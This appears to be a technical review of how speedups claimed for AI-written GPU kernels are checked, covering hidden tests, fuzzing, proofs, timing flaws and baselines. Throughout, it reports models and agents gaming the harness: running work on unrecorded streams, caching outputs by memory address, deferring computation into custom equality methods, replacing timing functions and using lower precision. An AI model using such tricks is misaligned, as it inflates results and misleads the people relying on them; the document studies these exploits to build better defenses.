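Of the 548 kernels that passed with five inputs, 136 (25%) differed from the reference on some other input in the same number format. This 25% isn't a bug rate, because some of the differences appear only on extreme values and others don't concern the output. One ReLU kernel overwrote its input, which a test with no negative numbers can't reveal.

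### Kernels fitted to the tested shape or configuration

Zhang and colleagues varied the input values in their hidden tests but not the shapes, because they accept kernels specialized to a known shape. One of GPT-5.5's kernels, for example, loops over exactly 64 channels. Because the compiler knows the loop's length, it can unroll the loop and keep intermediate values in registers, the fastest memory on the chip. The kernel reaches a 2.2x speedup, but would lose much of that gain if the length were unknown.

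An evaluation that tests only one input shape can miss some bugs. GPU kernels usually process a row in blocks of a fixed size and pad the last block if the row doesn't fill it. In softmax, the padding should be minus infinity, which adds nothing to the sum of exponentials because e^(-∞) is 0. If a kernel pads with 0 instead, each padded position adds 1 to the sum, because e^0 is 1. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, the kernel returns 1/4 for each number when the right answer is 1/3. A test that uses only rows of 256 in blocks of 256 would miss this bug, because those rows need no padding and the kernel's output is correct.

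Sarkar's study addresses this kind of bug with fuzzing, or running a program on many automatically generated inputs. For each test, the fuzzer picks dimensions from a list that includes both ordinary sizes, such as 256, and awkward ones, such as 1, 3, 7 and 1,025. It then compares the kernel's output with that of a double-precision CPU reference, using a tolerance set for that operation and number format. The softmax kernel with the wrong padding passed on all 10 regular shapes but failed on 6 of 10 boundary shapes.

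The full study used 26 kernels, 16 of them correct controls and 10 with a bug that Sarkar had planted. The bugs imitate mistakes that language models make, such as leaving out a square root or a factor of one half. Fuzzing caught all 10 bugs and passed all 16 controls on each of five types of NVIDIA GPU.

This shows that fuzzing can catch such bugs without false alarms, but not that it catches more than a simple test would. Sarkar reports that a fixed-shape check accepts the buggy kernels. But when Li and colleagues adapted eleven testing strategies to the same kernels, all eleven, including a plain check with five random inputs and a tolerance of 10^-2, caught all 10 bugs. A missing factor of one half doubles every output, so a test shouldn't need unusual shapes to catch it. Li and colleagues' broadest set of tests also flagged 7 of the 16 controls, mostly on numbers close to the largest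 the format can hold, so harsher inputs can reject good kernels too.

A kernel can also give the right output on every configuration but be fast only on the ones the harness measured. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) looked for this in 22 tasks for Apple's GPUs, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography. In each run, a model revised the best kernel so far for 10 to 15 rounds, and the harness kept a revision only if it scored better on a few known configurations. Gallego then ran the best kernel once on a configuration the search had never used, with a new size, a different parameter or differently distributed data.

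The search produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the one it started from. On the unseen configuration, 16 of them (30%) lost that gain. Some examples, with speedups over the starting kernel:

| Task and model | Known configurations | Unseen configuration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.14x | 0.90x | Fast code only for polynomials of degree 2 |
| 3D Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95x | 0.23x | Fast code only for the measured size |
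| Carry-less multiplication, Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.10x | 0.34x | Shared routine runs out of registers in the other mode |
| LogUp, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5x | Wrong output | Wrong constant in code for other configurations |
| 3D wave equation, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.26x | 1.00x | Starting kernel already near the hardware limit |

The wave-equation kernel's result does not indicate a fault, because the unseen configuration left no room for improvement. Gallego puts one other case in the same group, so 14 of the 53 gains (26%) depended on the tested configurations in a way that would mislead a user.

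A hidden test is less useful if models know or can guess what it contains. Three task descriptions in the study accidentally named the unseen configuration, and models wrote special code for it that passed. When Gallego removed the names and repeated the runs, the special code for those configurations disappeared, and one of GPT-5.5's gains on the unseen configuration fell from 2.31x to 0.68x. Models also wrote fast code for sizes that were powers of two, which are likely test sizes, and Gallego caught two of these kernels only because the unseen sizes included 192 and 1,536.

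The harness also has to time the kernel on the unseen configuration. Nine of the 16 failures were kernels tuned to the tested configurations, and eight of those gave correct output on the unseen configuration but ran slower than the starting kernel. A hidden test that checks only correctness, like the one Zhang and colleagues use, would have passed those eight.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a kernel may specialize because their tasks had different requirements. KernelBench specifies one shape per task, whereas Gallego's instructions required code that works for any parameters. An engineer who always runs the same shape can rely on a specialized kernel's speedup, but anyone else needs timings on other shapes. Gallego's 30% is a rough figure because it comes from one type of chip and one run for each task and model.

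### Outputs that change from run to run

In January 2026, a kernel from an AI agent at the startup Wafer scored 104.89x while reading uninitialized memory. Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) explains how it passed. The kernel combined a matrix multiplication, dropout (which randomly sets some values to zero during training) and softmax. It ran on an AMD MI300X, which gives each group of threads at most 65,536 bytes of fast shared memory. The kernel's main array took up all of it, and two small helper arrays needed another 256 bytes. AMD's software at the time launched the kernel anyway, and the kernel read and wrote the helper arrays beyond the limit.

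The softmax kernel's garbage output passed because the harness allowed errors of 0.001, which is far larger than the values it was checking. Softmax over 16,384 classes gives values of about 0.00006. Wafer's engineers became suspicious only because the speedup looked too good. They retested the kernel with their existing checks, and it passed again.

They then added a determinism check. The harness runs the kernel several times with the same input and random seed, and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. Garbage from uninitialized memory varies between runs, so the kernel fails. The check needs no tolerance because it compares the kernel's outputs only with each other. Adding it took little extra work because the harness already ran each kernel repeatedly to time it and discarded the outputs. A later version of AMD's software does not launch the kernel.

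Rerunning a kernel on the same input also catches many synchronization faults, in which one thread reads a value before another has finished writing it. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues planted such faults in their Level 1 kernels, producing 143 faulty versions that ran. Their tester flagged 92 of them, 90 by rerunning the kernel on the same input and two only by artificially delaying some threads. Of the 51 it missed, 31 had no effect on the output. The other 20 involved threads that run in lockstep, which the tester could not separate.

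A determinism check can reject a correct kernel that adds numbers in a varying order, though only one of the 100 kernels in that study did so. Its greater weakness is that wrong answers are often the same on every run, as with the all-zero softmax and the unchanged ReLU input. A harness therefore needs better inputs and tolerances as well as this check.

### Machine-checked proofs

Martínez and Sorensen argue that no set of tests is good enough, because a kernel could always contain a branch that misbehaves on untested inputs. They propose requiring a computer-checkable proof that covers every input. They used Kuiper, a language for GPU programs in which the programmer states what a kernel must compute and proves that it does. If the proof holds, Kuiper translates the program into CUDA.

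Coding agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 wrote the kernels and nearly all of the proofs, with human guidance and review. They first wrote a version that passed KernelBench's tests, then worked on the proof, which takes much more effort. They produced verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks. The proofs establish that each kernel stays within its memory, that its threads don't interfere with each other, and that it computes the intended function. A few technical lemmas still lack proofs, and small unverified programs on the CPU connect the kernels to the tests.

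For simple operations such as ReLU, the proof guarantees exactly the right output. (The paper's text counts 14 such tasks and its appendix marks 22.) For the rest, Kuiper uses an approximation relation, written ≈. If the computer's numbers x and y approximate the real numbers r and s, then

x + y ≈ r + s

where the sum on the left is rounded and the one on the right is exact. Two kernels that add the same numbers in different orders can give slightly different results, and Kuiper can still prove that both approximate the same exact sum. This removes the need to choose a tolerance, but it puts no limit on the error. The textbook multiplication that was off by 53.5 and the corrected version satisfy the same specification, so numerical accuracy still has to be tested.

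A proof also establishes only what is in its specification. Proving that a kernel runs safely, for example, does not show that its output is correct. Asking for proofs does not stop agents from taking shortcuts either. Early on, Martínez and Sorensen's agents submitted programs that simply called PyTorch, and test scripts with tolerances loose enough to pass. The researchers banned both, scanned the code for commands that skip a proof, and reviewed the results by hand.

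Most fast kernels are written in other languages and use hardware features that Kuiper doesn't support. For these, Vedadi Gargary and colleagues have an agent rewrite both the candidate and the reference as simpler programs whose outputs match the originals bit for bit in tests, and then prove that the simpler programs compute the same function. This worked for 11 of the 14 kernels they tried. Of the other three, two used operations that Kuiper lacked, and one replaced an exponential with an approximate formula, which may be accurate enough in practice but isn't mathematically equal. The median kernel took 143 minutes and 5.7 million tokens of model input. The result is weaker than a direct proof because the simpler program has only been tested against the original kernel.

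*SentryWard* (2026) applies formal verification to 189 configurations of kernels from widely used GPU libraries. Each analysis fixes the input shapes, so the results don't automatically apply to other shapes.

None of this shows that a kernel is fast. Kuiper's specifications leave out running time, and Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that their kernels can't yet compete with hand-tuned CUDA. *LARK* (2026), which uses the proof checker Lean, measures speed separately. In its final test, its checks rejected all 42 kernels with planted faults, but the researchers still had to time the verified kernels against PyTorch and the chip makers' libraries.

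A kernel can be proved correct even when its speedup is worthless. GPT-5.5's 235x kernel returned zeros for a task whose answer is always zero, so a proof of its correctness would be valid. The reported speedup will also be wrong if the harness stops timing before the kernel finishes, even if the kernel is proved correct.

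## Checking that the clock measures all the work

A harness can stop timing too early because a GPU program runs on two processors at once. The CPU, the computer's main processor, sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. A timer that measures only part of this work gives a running time that is too short.

### How a GPU timer works

When a Python program calls a GPU kernel, the CPU puts the request in a queue and goes on to its next instruction. Queuing the request takes microseconds, while the kernel may run for milliseconds. Reading the clock just before and just after the call therefore measures only how long the CPU took to make the request. To time the computation, the program must wait for the GPU to finish, a step called synchronization, before it reads the clock again.

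Most harnesses use CUDA events instead. An event is a marker in the GPU's queue, and the GPU records the time when it reaches the marker. The running time is the difference between the times recorded at the start and end markers.

Timing is difficult because a GPU can work through several queues, which CUDA calls streams. Operations in one stream run in order, but separate streams run independently and can overlap, which helps when two small operations fit on the chip together. A timing event belongs to one stream, and the GPU reaches it as soon as the earlier work in that stream is done, even if other streams are still running.

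Even with the markers in the right place, timings vary for ordinary reasons. GPUs change their clock speed with temperature and power. They also keep recently used data in a fast on-chip memory, the L2 cache, so a kernel that runs repeatedly on one input may read it faster than it would in normal use. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), NVIDIA's benchmark of 235 kernel problems, controls for both. Its harness locks the clock at 1,500 MHz on the B200, a data-center GPU, and clears the L2 cache before every timed run by filling 256 MB of memory with zeros. Without a locked clock, a candidate identical to the baseline could appear 1.2x faster because the GPU ran at 1,800 MHz for the candidate and 1,500 MHz for the baseline. That error is serious when comparing good kernels, but work that the timer misses altogether can produce apparent speedups of 100x or more.

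### Work on an unrecorded stream

The original KernelBench harness put both of its markers in the main stream. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, describe candidates that created extra streams and did their work there. Suppose the baseline takes 5 milliseconds, and a candidate does exactly the same work on a second stream, where the CPU needs 0.02 milliseconds to queue it:

| Time | Main stream | Second stream |
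|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Start marker | Empty |
| 0.02 ms | End marker | Kernel starts |
| 5.02 ms | Empty | Kernel finishes |

The harness computes a speedup of 5 / 0.02, or 250x, for a candidate that is no faster than the baseline. The harness waits for the whole GPU to finish only after the end marker, so the measured time doesn't include the wait. The output may be complete by the time anyone looks at it, so nothing seems wrong.

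Such a candidate would also be unsafe to use, because the next operation in the main stream does not wait for the second stream and may read a half-written array. Adding the missing wait corrects the output but removes the speedup.

Li, Wang and colleagues repaired the harness by making the main stream wait for all of the candidate's streams before the end marker. In the example, the GPU then reaches the marker at 5.02 milliseconds and the speedup falls to 1.00x. The repair works only if the harness has a complete list of the candidate's streams. A simpler method is to make the CPU wait for all work on the GPU to finish before it places the end marker. This needs no list, but it adds a small delay that matters for kernels lasting microseconds.

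Anyone with a copy of the kernel can check for hidden work by timing a long batch of runs with an ordinary clock, synchronizing the whole GPU before starting the clock and again before stopping it. In the example, 1,000 runs would take about 5 seconds by the clock and 0.02 seconds by the markers.

Candidates can also hide work outside the streams. Lin and colleagues found some that passed it to a background Python thread, which kept running after the main function returned. Waiting for the GPU to finish may not catch this work, because the thread may not have queued it yet. Their harness therefore counts running threads. Other candidates misused `torch.jit.fork`, a PyTorch function that runs a task in parallel. To catch these, Lin and colleagues rely on an LLM judge that reads the code.

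One case involved a CUDA graph, which records a series of GPU operations once so that a program can replay them with a single command. PyTorch records the graph on its own stream. One candidate used a kernel written in CuTe DSL, an NVIDIA programming language, and didn't pass that stream to the kernel. During the recording, the kernel ran and filled the output array with correct numbers, but the graph didn't capture it. Every later replay did no work and took almost no time, but the correct numbers were still in the array. Lin and colleagues class this as a sophisticated exploit, although a programmer could make the same mistake by forgetting one argument. A harness could detect it by changing the input before a replay and checking whether the output changes too.

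Lin and colleagues' main defense against hidden streams is to forbid candidates from using streams at all. This also rules out legitimate overlap, and they acknowledge that submitted kernels may be unable to match a baseline optimized by PyTorch's compiler. They accept this limitation because large language-model kernels usually fill the GPU and gain little from extra streams.

### The CUDA-L1 claim

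The stream flaw features in the largest published revision of a kernel result since Sakana AI's. CUDA-L1 is a language model that a team called DeepReinforce trained with reinforcement learning to write faster kernels, using the measured speedup as the reward. The team submitted its paper on 21 July 2025. The original abstract, which the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1* still displays, claimed an average speedup of 17.7x over all 250 KernelBench tasks and a peak of 449x. By the paper's sixth version, dated 13 August, the figures were much lower:

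| | Original abstract | Version of 13 August |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speedup | 17.7x | 3.12x |
| Median speedup | Not given | 1.42x |
| Peak speedup | 449x | 120x |

The original abstract also gave averages for five other types of GPU, all between 13.9x and 19.0x. Similar results across different chip designs make a hardware fault an unlikely explanation. They don't rule out faulty timing code, because the same code used on every chip would miss the same work each time.

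Outside testers had found problems in every result they examined. One of them listed the group's objections on the Hugging Face page:

- The harness timed work on extra streams without proper synchronization.
- It didn't clear the GPU's caches between runs.
- Some kernels passed the correctness check with results cached during warm-up, then gave wrong results afterwards.
- The baselines were weak, and some candidates used CUDA graphs or faster PyTorch settings that the baseline didn't.
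- Some candidates contained no new CUDA code and only called PyTorch.

This tester picked five tasks at random, corrected these problems, and found speedups below 1.5x on all five. The team replied that it had fixed the synchronization and added comparisons with stronger baselines.

Five tasks give only a rough check on the revised figures. With a median of 1.42x, a little over half of the 250 tasks should fall below 1.5x, and five random tasks would all do so only about 4% of the time. The tester's results are therefore somewhat worse than the revised figures imply. A likely reason is that the tester also removed the CUDA graphs and PyTorch settings, some of which the team still counts toward its kernels' gains.

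In the August version, Li, Wang and colleagues explain that 82 of the 250 kernels (32.8%) in their "initial implementation" used the stream flaw, which produced an overall speedup of 18x. If the other 168 kernels averaged 3.12x, the 82 must have averaged about 48x:

(250 × 18 - 168 × 3.12) / 82 ≈ 48

This 18x may be the published 17.7x, since the numbers are close, both are overall figures for the same benchmark, and the testers found the synchronization error in the released work. However, Li, Wang and colleagues don't connect the two. They write that they identified the exploits during their initial training. If that training happened before July, it is unclear why the first abstract had such high figures. DeepReinforce's blog post *CUDA-L1* (2025) doesn't settle the question either. It calls the 18x speedups "entirely fake" and gives the corrected averages but is still dated 21 July, so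 the team has evidently edited it since. The stream flaw probably accounts for much of the fall from 17.7x to 3.12x, but nobody has published a breakdown.

Some of the corrected figures are also inconsistent. The original average speedup for the H100 was 17.8x. DeepReinforce now gives 3.85x in its post and 2.39x in its introduction on Hugging Face.

The August paper describes an unusually careful procedure for dealing with noise. Each candidate had a GPU to itself for 30 minutes, enough for tens of thousands of runs or more, and the harness ran the reference and candidate in random order. It split the measurements into seven groups, discarded the result if the groups differed too much, and took the median of their averages. If a speedup exceeded 3x, or was more than twice the previous best, the team repeated the measurement on another GPU of the same type and accepted it only if the two results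 were within 10% of each other. None of this would expose the stream flaw, because a timer that misses the second stream misses it on every run and every GPU, so repeated measurements still agree closely.

The procedure also treats a sudden large speedup as probable "GPU turbulence", and repeating the measurement on a second GPU is a sensible test for that. Checking whether the timing leaves out some of the work requires a second measurement that uses a different method.

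Fixing the timer removed this exploit, but the model had found others. It shrank batch sizes and other dimensions so that its kernels had less to compute, and it stored old results for reuse. Li, Wang and colleagues added general defenses to the training. When a candidate's reward jumped, another model, DeepSeek-R1, examined the code using a prompt that included the three most similar known exploits. It recognized exploits over 60% of the time. If that rate were exactly 60% and its errors were independent, it would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of catching all of ten exploiting candidates.

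The second defense limits the reward. The training code subtracts the average reward, divides by the standard deviation, and caps the result at 1.5. A false 100x speedup then counts no more than any other result that reaches the cap, which keeps a single exploit from dominating the training. But it still earns the highest possible reward, so the model continues to learn from it. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that prompt instructions weren't enough to stop the stream exploit and that the measurement had to change.

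### Results replayed from a cache

A timing loop repeats the same computation many times, so a candidate can do the work once, store the answer, and return the stored copy in every later run. If the first run happens during warm-up or the correctness check, the timed runs never include the computation.

The candidate must recognize the input, most easily by its memory address, which PyTorch code can read with `data_ptr()`. A dictionary indexed by that address is the clearest sign of the exploit. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the exploit in a project where teams of Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote three kernels for language models. One was a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each piece of text through a few of many subnetworks. The harness reused input addresses on every run, and the agents could read all of the project's code. In early runs, they added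 a cache, and the measured speedup sometimes exceeded 1,000x. The finished kernel, which computes its output every time, achieved a 92.68x speedup over the PyTorch reference.

Luo and colleagues responded by instructing every agent, in its prompt, not to recognize inputs by identity, reuse buffers from earlier runs, or take other shortcuts tied to particular test samples. Their test environment also copied the input tensors and cleared the GPU's cache. These measures mattered because no human reviewed the kernel code.

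Some outside evidence suggests that the final mixture-of-experts result is real. The team wrote the kernel for a contest, and in the official evaluation it ran 1.71x faster than the kernel in FlashInfer, an established library. The team's own measurements imply a ratio of 1.97x (92.68 / 47.08), so the contest supports most but not all of the advantage.

A large speedup doesn't by itself show that a kernel is reusing a cached output. Luo and colleagues report a 1,101x speedup for another of their kernels that they consider genuine. That kernel picks the 2,048 most relevant pieces of text from a sequence. If the sequence has 2,048 or fewer, the kernel can select them all and skip the scoring that the PyTorch reference still performs. This applied to 69 of the 128 test cases. The shortcut is valid for any input of that length, whereas the cached output would be useless on a new input.

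Storing results between runs is sometimes legitimate too. A trained network's weights don't change from one input to the next, so a program can rearrange them once and keep the result. When a candidate does this, Luo and colleagues require separate timings for the first run and later runs. If the preparation takes 10 milliseconds, each run after that takes 1 millisecond, and the baseline takes 2 milliseconds, then the first run, including preparation, has a speedup of 2 / 11, or 0.18x, and later runs have a speedup of 2x. The candidate breaks even after ten runs, so whether it is worth using depends on how often the user has to prepare the weights again.

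To defeat caches indexed by memory address, a harness can give the candidate a new copy of the input on each run. But PyTorch reuses freed memory, so the new copy can land at an old address. Lin and colleagues therefore place the inputs in a large reserved block and shift them by 256 bytes on every run.

Giving the inputs new memory addresses doesn't stop a candidate that recognizes the numbers themselves, or one that returns its last output whatever it receives. Lin and colleagues list a related exploit in which the candidate computes the answer until it has passed the correctness check once, then stops computing it. They run several correctness trials with different random inputs. A more direct fix is to also change the numbers between timed runs and compare the output of a randomly chosen timed run with the reference. The harness can prepare the inputs and make the comparison while the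 timer is off, so neither affects the measured speed.

The check has to be strict enough to reject an old answer. In the CUDA-L1 training, some candidates returned a result cached for an earlier input that had the same memory address. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that this should fail, but a few candidates passed because the old and new answers differed by less than the tolerance. Tasks with tiny or nearly constant outputs are therefore also vulnerable to this timing exploit.

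### Results computed after the clock stops

A candidate can also postpone the work until after the timer stops. It returns an object that behaves like a PyTorch tensor (an array of numbers) but contains only instructions for computing one. Python lets programmers define what happens when code compares such an object with something else, and Lin and colleagues found candidates that did their computation at that point. The comparison then received the correct numbers, so the candidates passed with a recorded running time close to zero.

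A new subclass of `torch.Tensor` and a custom `__eq__` method, which Python calls to test equality, are suspicious signs in the code. Python's usual type test, `isinstance`, accepts any subclass of the expected class, so the disguised object passes. Lin and colleagues replace it with a one-line check that the output's type is exactly `torch.Tensor`. The harness should run this check on the object the timed run returned, before anything else uses it.

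Synchronizing with the GPU reveals work on a hidden stream, because the kernel is already running when the timer stops. If the work is postponed, the GPU has not yet received it, so synchronization returns immediately and does not reveal it.

### Replaced timing functions

If the candidate runs in the same Python process as the harness, it can change the harness itself. Python lets any code replace a function in a loaded library, a practice called monkey patching. Lin and colleagues found candidates that replaced `Event.elapsed_time`, the PyTorch function that returns the time between two markers, and `do_bench`, a ready-made benchmarking function. A replacement that divides the true time by 100 makes every kernel look 100 times faster, and the kernel's output can still be correct.

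A reviewer should check the candidate's code for any assignment to a name that belongs to PyTorch or the harness, since a kernel has no reason to make one. An automatic check can record the memory addresses of the critical functions before the candidate runs and verify afterwards that they haven't changed. Lin and colleagues do this, and run each candidate in a separate process so that damage can't carry over to the next. They also prepare the reference outputs and timings outside that process, so a candidate can't inflate its speedup by making the baseline look slow.

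A before-and-after check could in principle miss a replacement function that returns a false time and then restores the original. Timing from another process gives stronger protection because the candidate can't rewrite functions there.

Hidden binary code makes all of these signs harder to spot. Some submissions to the NVIDIA benchmark stored machine code as a long string of text and loaded it while running. A person or LLM judge reading the source would see only the string.

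### What NVIDIA's checks rejected

Lin and colleagues counted the exploits among the submissions that their own optimizing agents made while working on the benchmark. Runtime checks and an LLM judge together rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of about 4,060:

| Exploit | Submissions rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
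| Work on unrecorded streams | 100 | 2.5% |
| Cached output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other | 29 | 0.7% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the four counts that Lin and colleagues give. It includes parallel tasks, background threads and candidates that stopped computing after one successful check.

In the largest group, the candidates calculated with 16-bit numbers where the task specified 32-bit ones, then converted the result back. The shorter numbers take half the memory and allow faster arithmetic, so the timing is accurate, but the candidate has done an easier job. Between 1 and 2, rounding to the nearest 16-bit number causes an error of up to about 0.0005. An error of that size passes KernelBench's original tolerance of 10^-2 but can fail a tolerance of 10^-4. Lin and colleagues set the tolerance for each problem by measuring how much the reference's results vary, then adding a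 25% margin.

Whether lower precision counts as an exploit depends on the user's needs. Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance. Without the lower-precision submissions, 330 remain, or about 8%. Nearly all of them would have produced a false running time, and a tighter tolerance would have caught few.

The counts cover only what the checks detected, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often the checks miss an exploit or reject a legitimate kernel. Because new exploits still appear occasionally, a person reviews every candidate before it becomes one of the benchmark's baselines.

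## Choosing a fair baseline and a fair average

A kernel can be correct and properly timed and still show a speedup only because the baseline is slow. If the baseline takes twice as long as it needs to, every speedup measured against it doubles. Speedups can be inflated in this way when the baseline runs with standard hardware acceleration switched off, when the task is so short that starting the kernel takes most of the time, or when only the candidate kernel uses a PyTorch feature that the baseline could also use. A few inflated results can then make the average speedup over many tasks look impressive.

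### Equal precision

Tensor Cores are units on NVIDIA GPUs that multiply small blocks of numbers much faster than the chip's general-purpose units. TF32 lets them handle 32-bit numbers by keeping only 10 of the 23 bits that store each number's digits.

PyTorch leaves TF32 off by default for matrix multiplication and on for convolutions. Its documentation recommends turning it on for both if a network doesn't need full precision. A post on the developers' forum, *PyTorch and TensorFloat32*, warns that a few programs lose noticeable accuracy with TF32. Either setting can be reasonable, but a fair comparison uses the same one for the baseline and the candidate. Suppose a multiplication takes 4 milliseconds at full precision and 1 millisecond with TF32. A candidate that uses TF32 and takes 1.1 milliseconds is 3.6x as fast as the full-precision baseline but 0.91x as fast as the TF32 one.

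Zhang and colleagues built KernelBench-Verified to measure how much this matters. In May 2026 they used NVIDIA's H200 GPU to test seven models on the 250 KernelBench tasks, except the three whose answer is always zero. Each model wrote five kernels per task from a single prompt, without feedback, and only the fastest correct one counted. They scored the kernels with and without TF32 in the baseline, and with and without the hidden tests.

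GPT-5.5 was still the best of the seven models after both corrections, though its average speedup fell from 1.43x to 0.88x. On Level 2, where many tasks contain a matrix multiplication, the TF32 baseline alone cut its average from 1.67x to 0.88x, and the hidden tests lowered it to 0.85x. With both corrections, no model averaged 1x or more on any level.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the tasks that each correction affected:

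| Level | Baseline only | Hidden tests only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 26 | 0 | 58 |
| 2 | 32 | 2 | 5 | 61 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 43 |
| All | 53 (21.2%) | 29 (11.6%) | 6 (2.4%) | 162 (64.8%) |

A task counted as affected by the baseline if the speedup of at least one of the seven models fell by half or more, which requires the baseline to become at least twice as fast. A task counted as affected by the hidden tests if at least one model's kernel passed the standard test but failed a hidden one. Because one model is enough, the share of affected tasks would be lower for any single model.

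The new baseline may overcorrect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it penalizes models that leave matrix multiplication to NVIDIA's library, which suggests that TF32 was on for the baseline but not for candidates that called the library with its default settings. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 left a multiplication to the library, merged the operations after it into one kernel, and scored 0.21x. Zhang and colleagues say that merging could save at most 0.15 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds. A small saving doesn't explain why the program was almost five times slower than the baseline, but multiplying without TF32 could. If that is what happened, part of the fall to 0.88x comes from comparing full-precision candidates with a lower-precision baseline.

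A second experiment largely avoids this problem by using BF16, a 16-bit number format for which PyTorch uses Tensor Cores by default, so both the baseline and the model's code can use them. In BF16, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63x on Level 2 and 1.12x on Level 3, but only 0.90x on Level 1. The kernel design that had scored 0.21x now scored 1.70x. The Level 2 average covers only the 84.5% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solved in BF16, compared with 99% in the main experiment, and leaving out the unsolved tasks may have raised it. Even so, the result is good evidence that models can beat ordinary PyTorch at equal precision.

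Zhang and colleagues list single-turn generation and the use of one GPU type among their study's limits. A system that gets feedback over many rounds would probably write faster kernels, but it could also find more ways to exploit a loose precision rule. *KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, in which the planning agent was warned against using TF32 in matrix multiplication but the agent that wrote the code was sometimes told to use it.

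Poddar and colleagues' system averaged speedups of 1.40x, 1.15x and 1.07x on the three levels of KernelBench. Seventeen of the winning kernels used lower-precision matrix arithmetic or left the precision setting unspecified. When the researchers counted those 17 as 1x, meaning no speedup, the averages fell to 1.14x, 1.07x and 1.04x. The drop is an upper limit on how much lower precision contributed, because some of the 17 kernels also had better algorithms.

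Researchers can fix the precision in advance so that no change of precision counts as a gain. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) does this by keeping full precision in both the baseline and the code compared with it.

### Eager PyTorch or torch.compile

By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, starting a separate kernel for each operation as it comes up. A user can instead pass the model to `torch.compile`, which analyzes the computation as a whole, merges neighboring operations and generates new kernels for them. KernelBench and KernelBench-Verified both use eager mode as the baseline.

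The choice of baseline matters because merging operations is also one of the main ways AI-written kernels gain speed. Poddar and colleagues found that compiled PyTorch was 1.22x, 1.56x and 1.43x faster than eager mode on Levels 1, 2 and 3. A candidate that beats eager mode by 1.5x on a typical Level 2 task may therefore be no faster than the compiled version, which a user can get with one line of code. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports that trivial changes that slightly beat eager mode usually fail to beat the compiled version.

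However, Ouyang and colleagues found that compiling slowed many of the original, very small Level 1 tasks by adding runtime overhead. DeepSeek-R1 beat eager mode on 12% of those tasks and the compiled version on 38%. On Level 2, it beat the compiled baseline on 28% to 52% of tasks, depending on the compiler settings. Ouyang and colleagues chose eager mode as their baseline because of this variation. Zhang and colleagues add that `torch.compile` fails on some programs, and that they wanted their results to remain comparable with earlier ones.

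Those are good reasons for a benchmark to keep eager mode, but someone deciding whether to adopt a kernel needs to know how it compares with the fastest alternative they could easily use. Eager mode is the right baseline if their program doesn't compile, or if it runs too briefly for the speedup to make up for the compilation time. In most other cases, the right baseline is `torch.compile`.

Either eager mode or compiled code can be faster, so the safest approach is to time eager mode and several compiler settings on each task and use the fastest as the baseline. *FLASH-MAXSIM* (2026), which presents a kernel for document search, does this in one of its comparisons. At one input size, the compiler's most thorough setting took about 6.9 milliseconds, while eager mode took 6.6.

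A company that already serves models with specialized software needs a stronger baseline still. Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *FastKernels*, compared AI-written kernels with those that production systems use, then put them into complete models. For the five agents they tested, speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25x for the complete model. Some shrinkage is unavoidable. If a kernel accounts for a fraction f of the total running time and becomes s times faster, the whole program speeds up by

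1 / ((1 - f) + f / s)

If a kernel takes 20% of a program's running time, making the kernel 5x faster speeds up the whole program by 1 / (0.8 + 0.04), or 1.19x. Kernels can also lose their advantage when they run alongside other code. One of Poddar and colleagues' kernels was 30.75x faster in isolation, but the program that contained it ran slightly slower than before.

### Launch overhead and CUDA graphs

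The CPU needs time to launch each kernel. *New GPU developments in the Madgraph CUDACPP plugin* (2025), a paper on physics software, says launch overheads of about 10 microseconds are not uncommon. This hardly matters with long kernels, because the CPU can queue the next kernel while the GPU is still busy. With short ones, the GPU finishes before the next kernel is ready and has to wait for it.

Launch overhead can hide a real improvement. If a kernel takes 10 microseconds to launch and 2 to compute, a candidate that computes twice as fast takes 11 microseconds in total instead of 12, a speedup of 1.09x.

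Testing on small inputs can also produce a large speedup without any faster computation. Suppose the baseline runs seven kernels in a row, each with 10 microseconds of fixed overhead and 2 microseconds of computation, for a total of 84 microseconds. A candidate that does the same arithmetic in one kernel takes 10 + 14 = 24 microseconds, a speedup of 3.5x. On inputs a thousand times larger, both versions compute for about 14 milliseconds and the speedup is close to 1x, apart from any savings in memory transfers. The 3.5x speedup is real for someone who runs the small inputs, but it would be a false gain if claimed for large ones.

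CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded series of GPU operations with one command, remove most of this overhead without any new kernel. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) found that the CPU needed 1.9 microseconds to launch a graph of one kernel and only 5.9 microseconds for a graph of 2,000. *Scalable hybrid quantum Monte Carlo simulation of U(1) gauge field* (2025) reports speedups of about 2x to 5x from CUDA graphs on problems of moderate size, and less on larger ones. Its custom kernels gave a separate speedup, and the two multiplied. A candidate that gains 3x from a better kernel and 3x from a CUDA graph will therefore show a 9x speedup over a baseline that has neither.

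Li, Wang and colleagues tested the CUDA-L1 kernels against baselines with CUDA graphs. They used Claude 4 to add the graphs to KernelBench's 250 reference programs, which worked for 229 of them. On the A100, the GPU used in training, 90% of the kernels were more than 1% faster than the ordinary baseline, but only 64% were more than 1% faster than the baseline with graphs. On the H100, the median speedup was 1.32x over the ordinary baseline and 1.04x over the one with graphs.

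CUDA graphs are a legitimate optimization that users may want, but they have drawbacks that a speedup figure doesn't reflect. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, points out that each graph works only for fixed input dimensions and reserves its own GPU memory.

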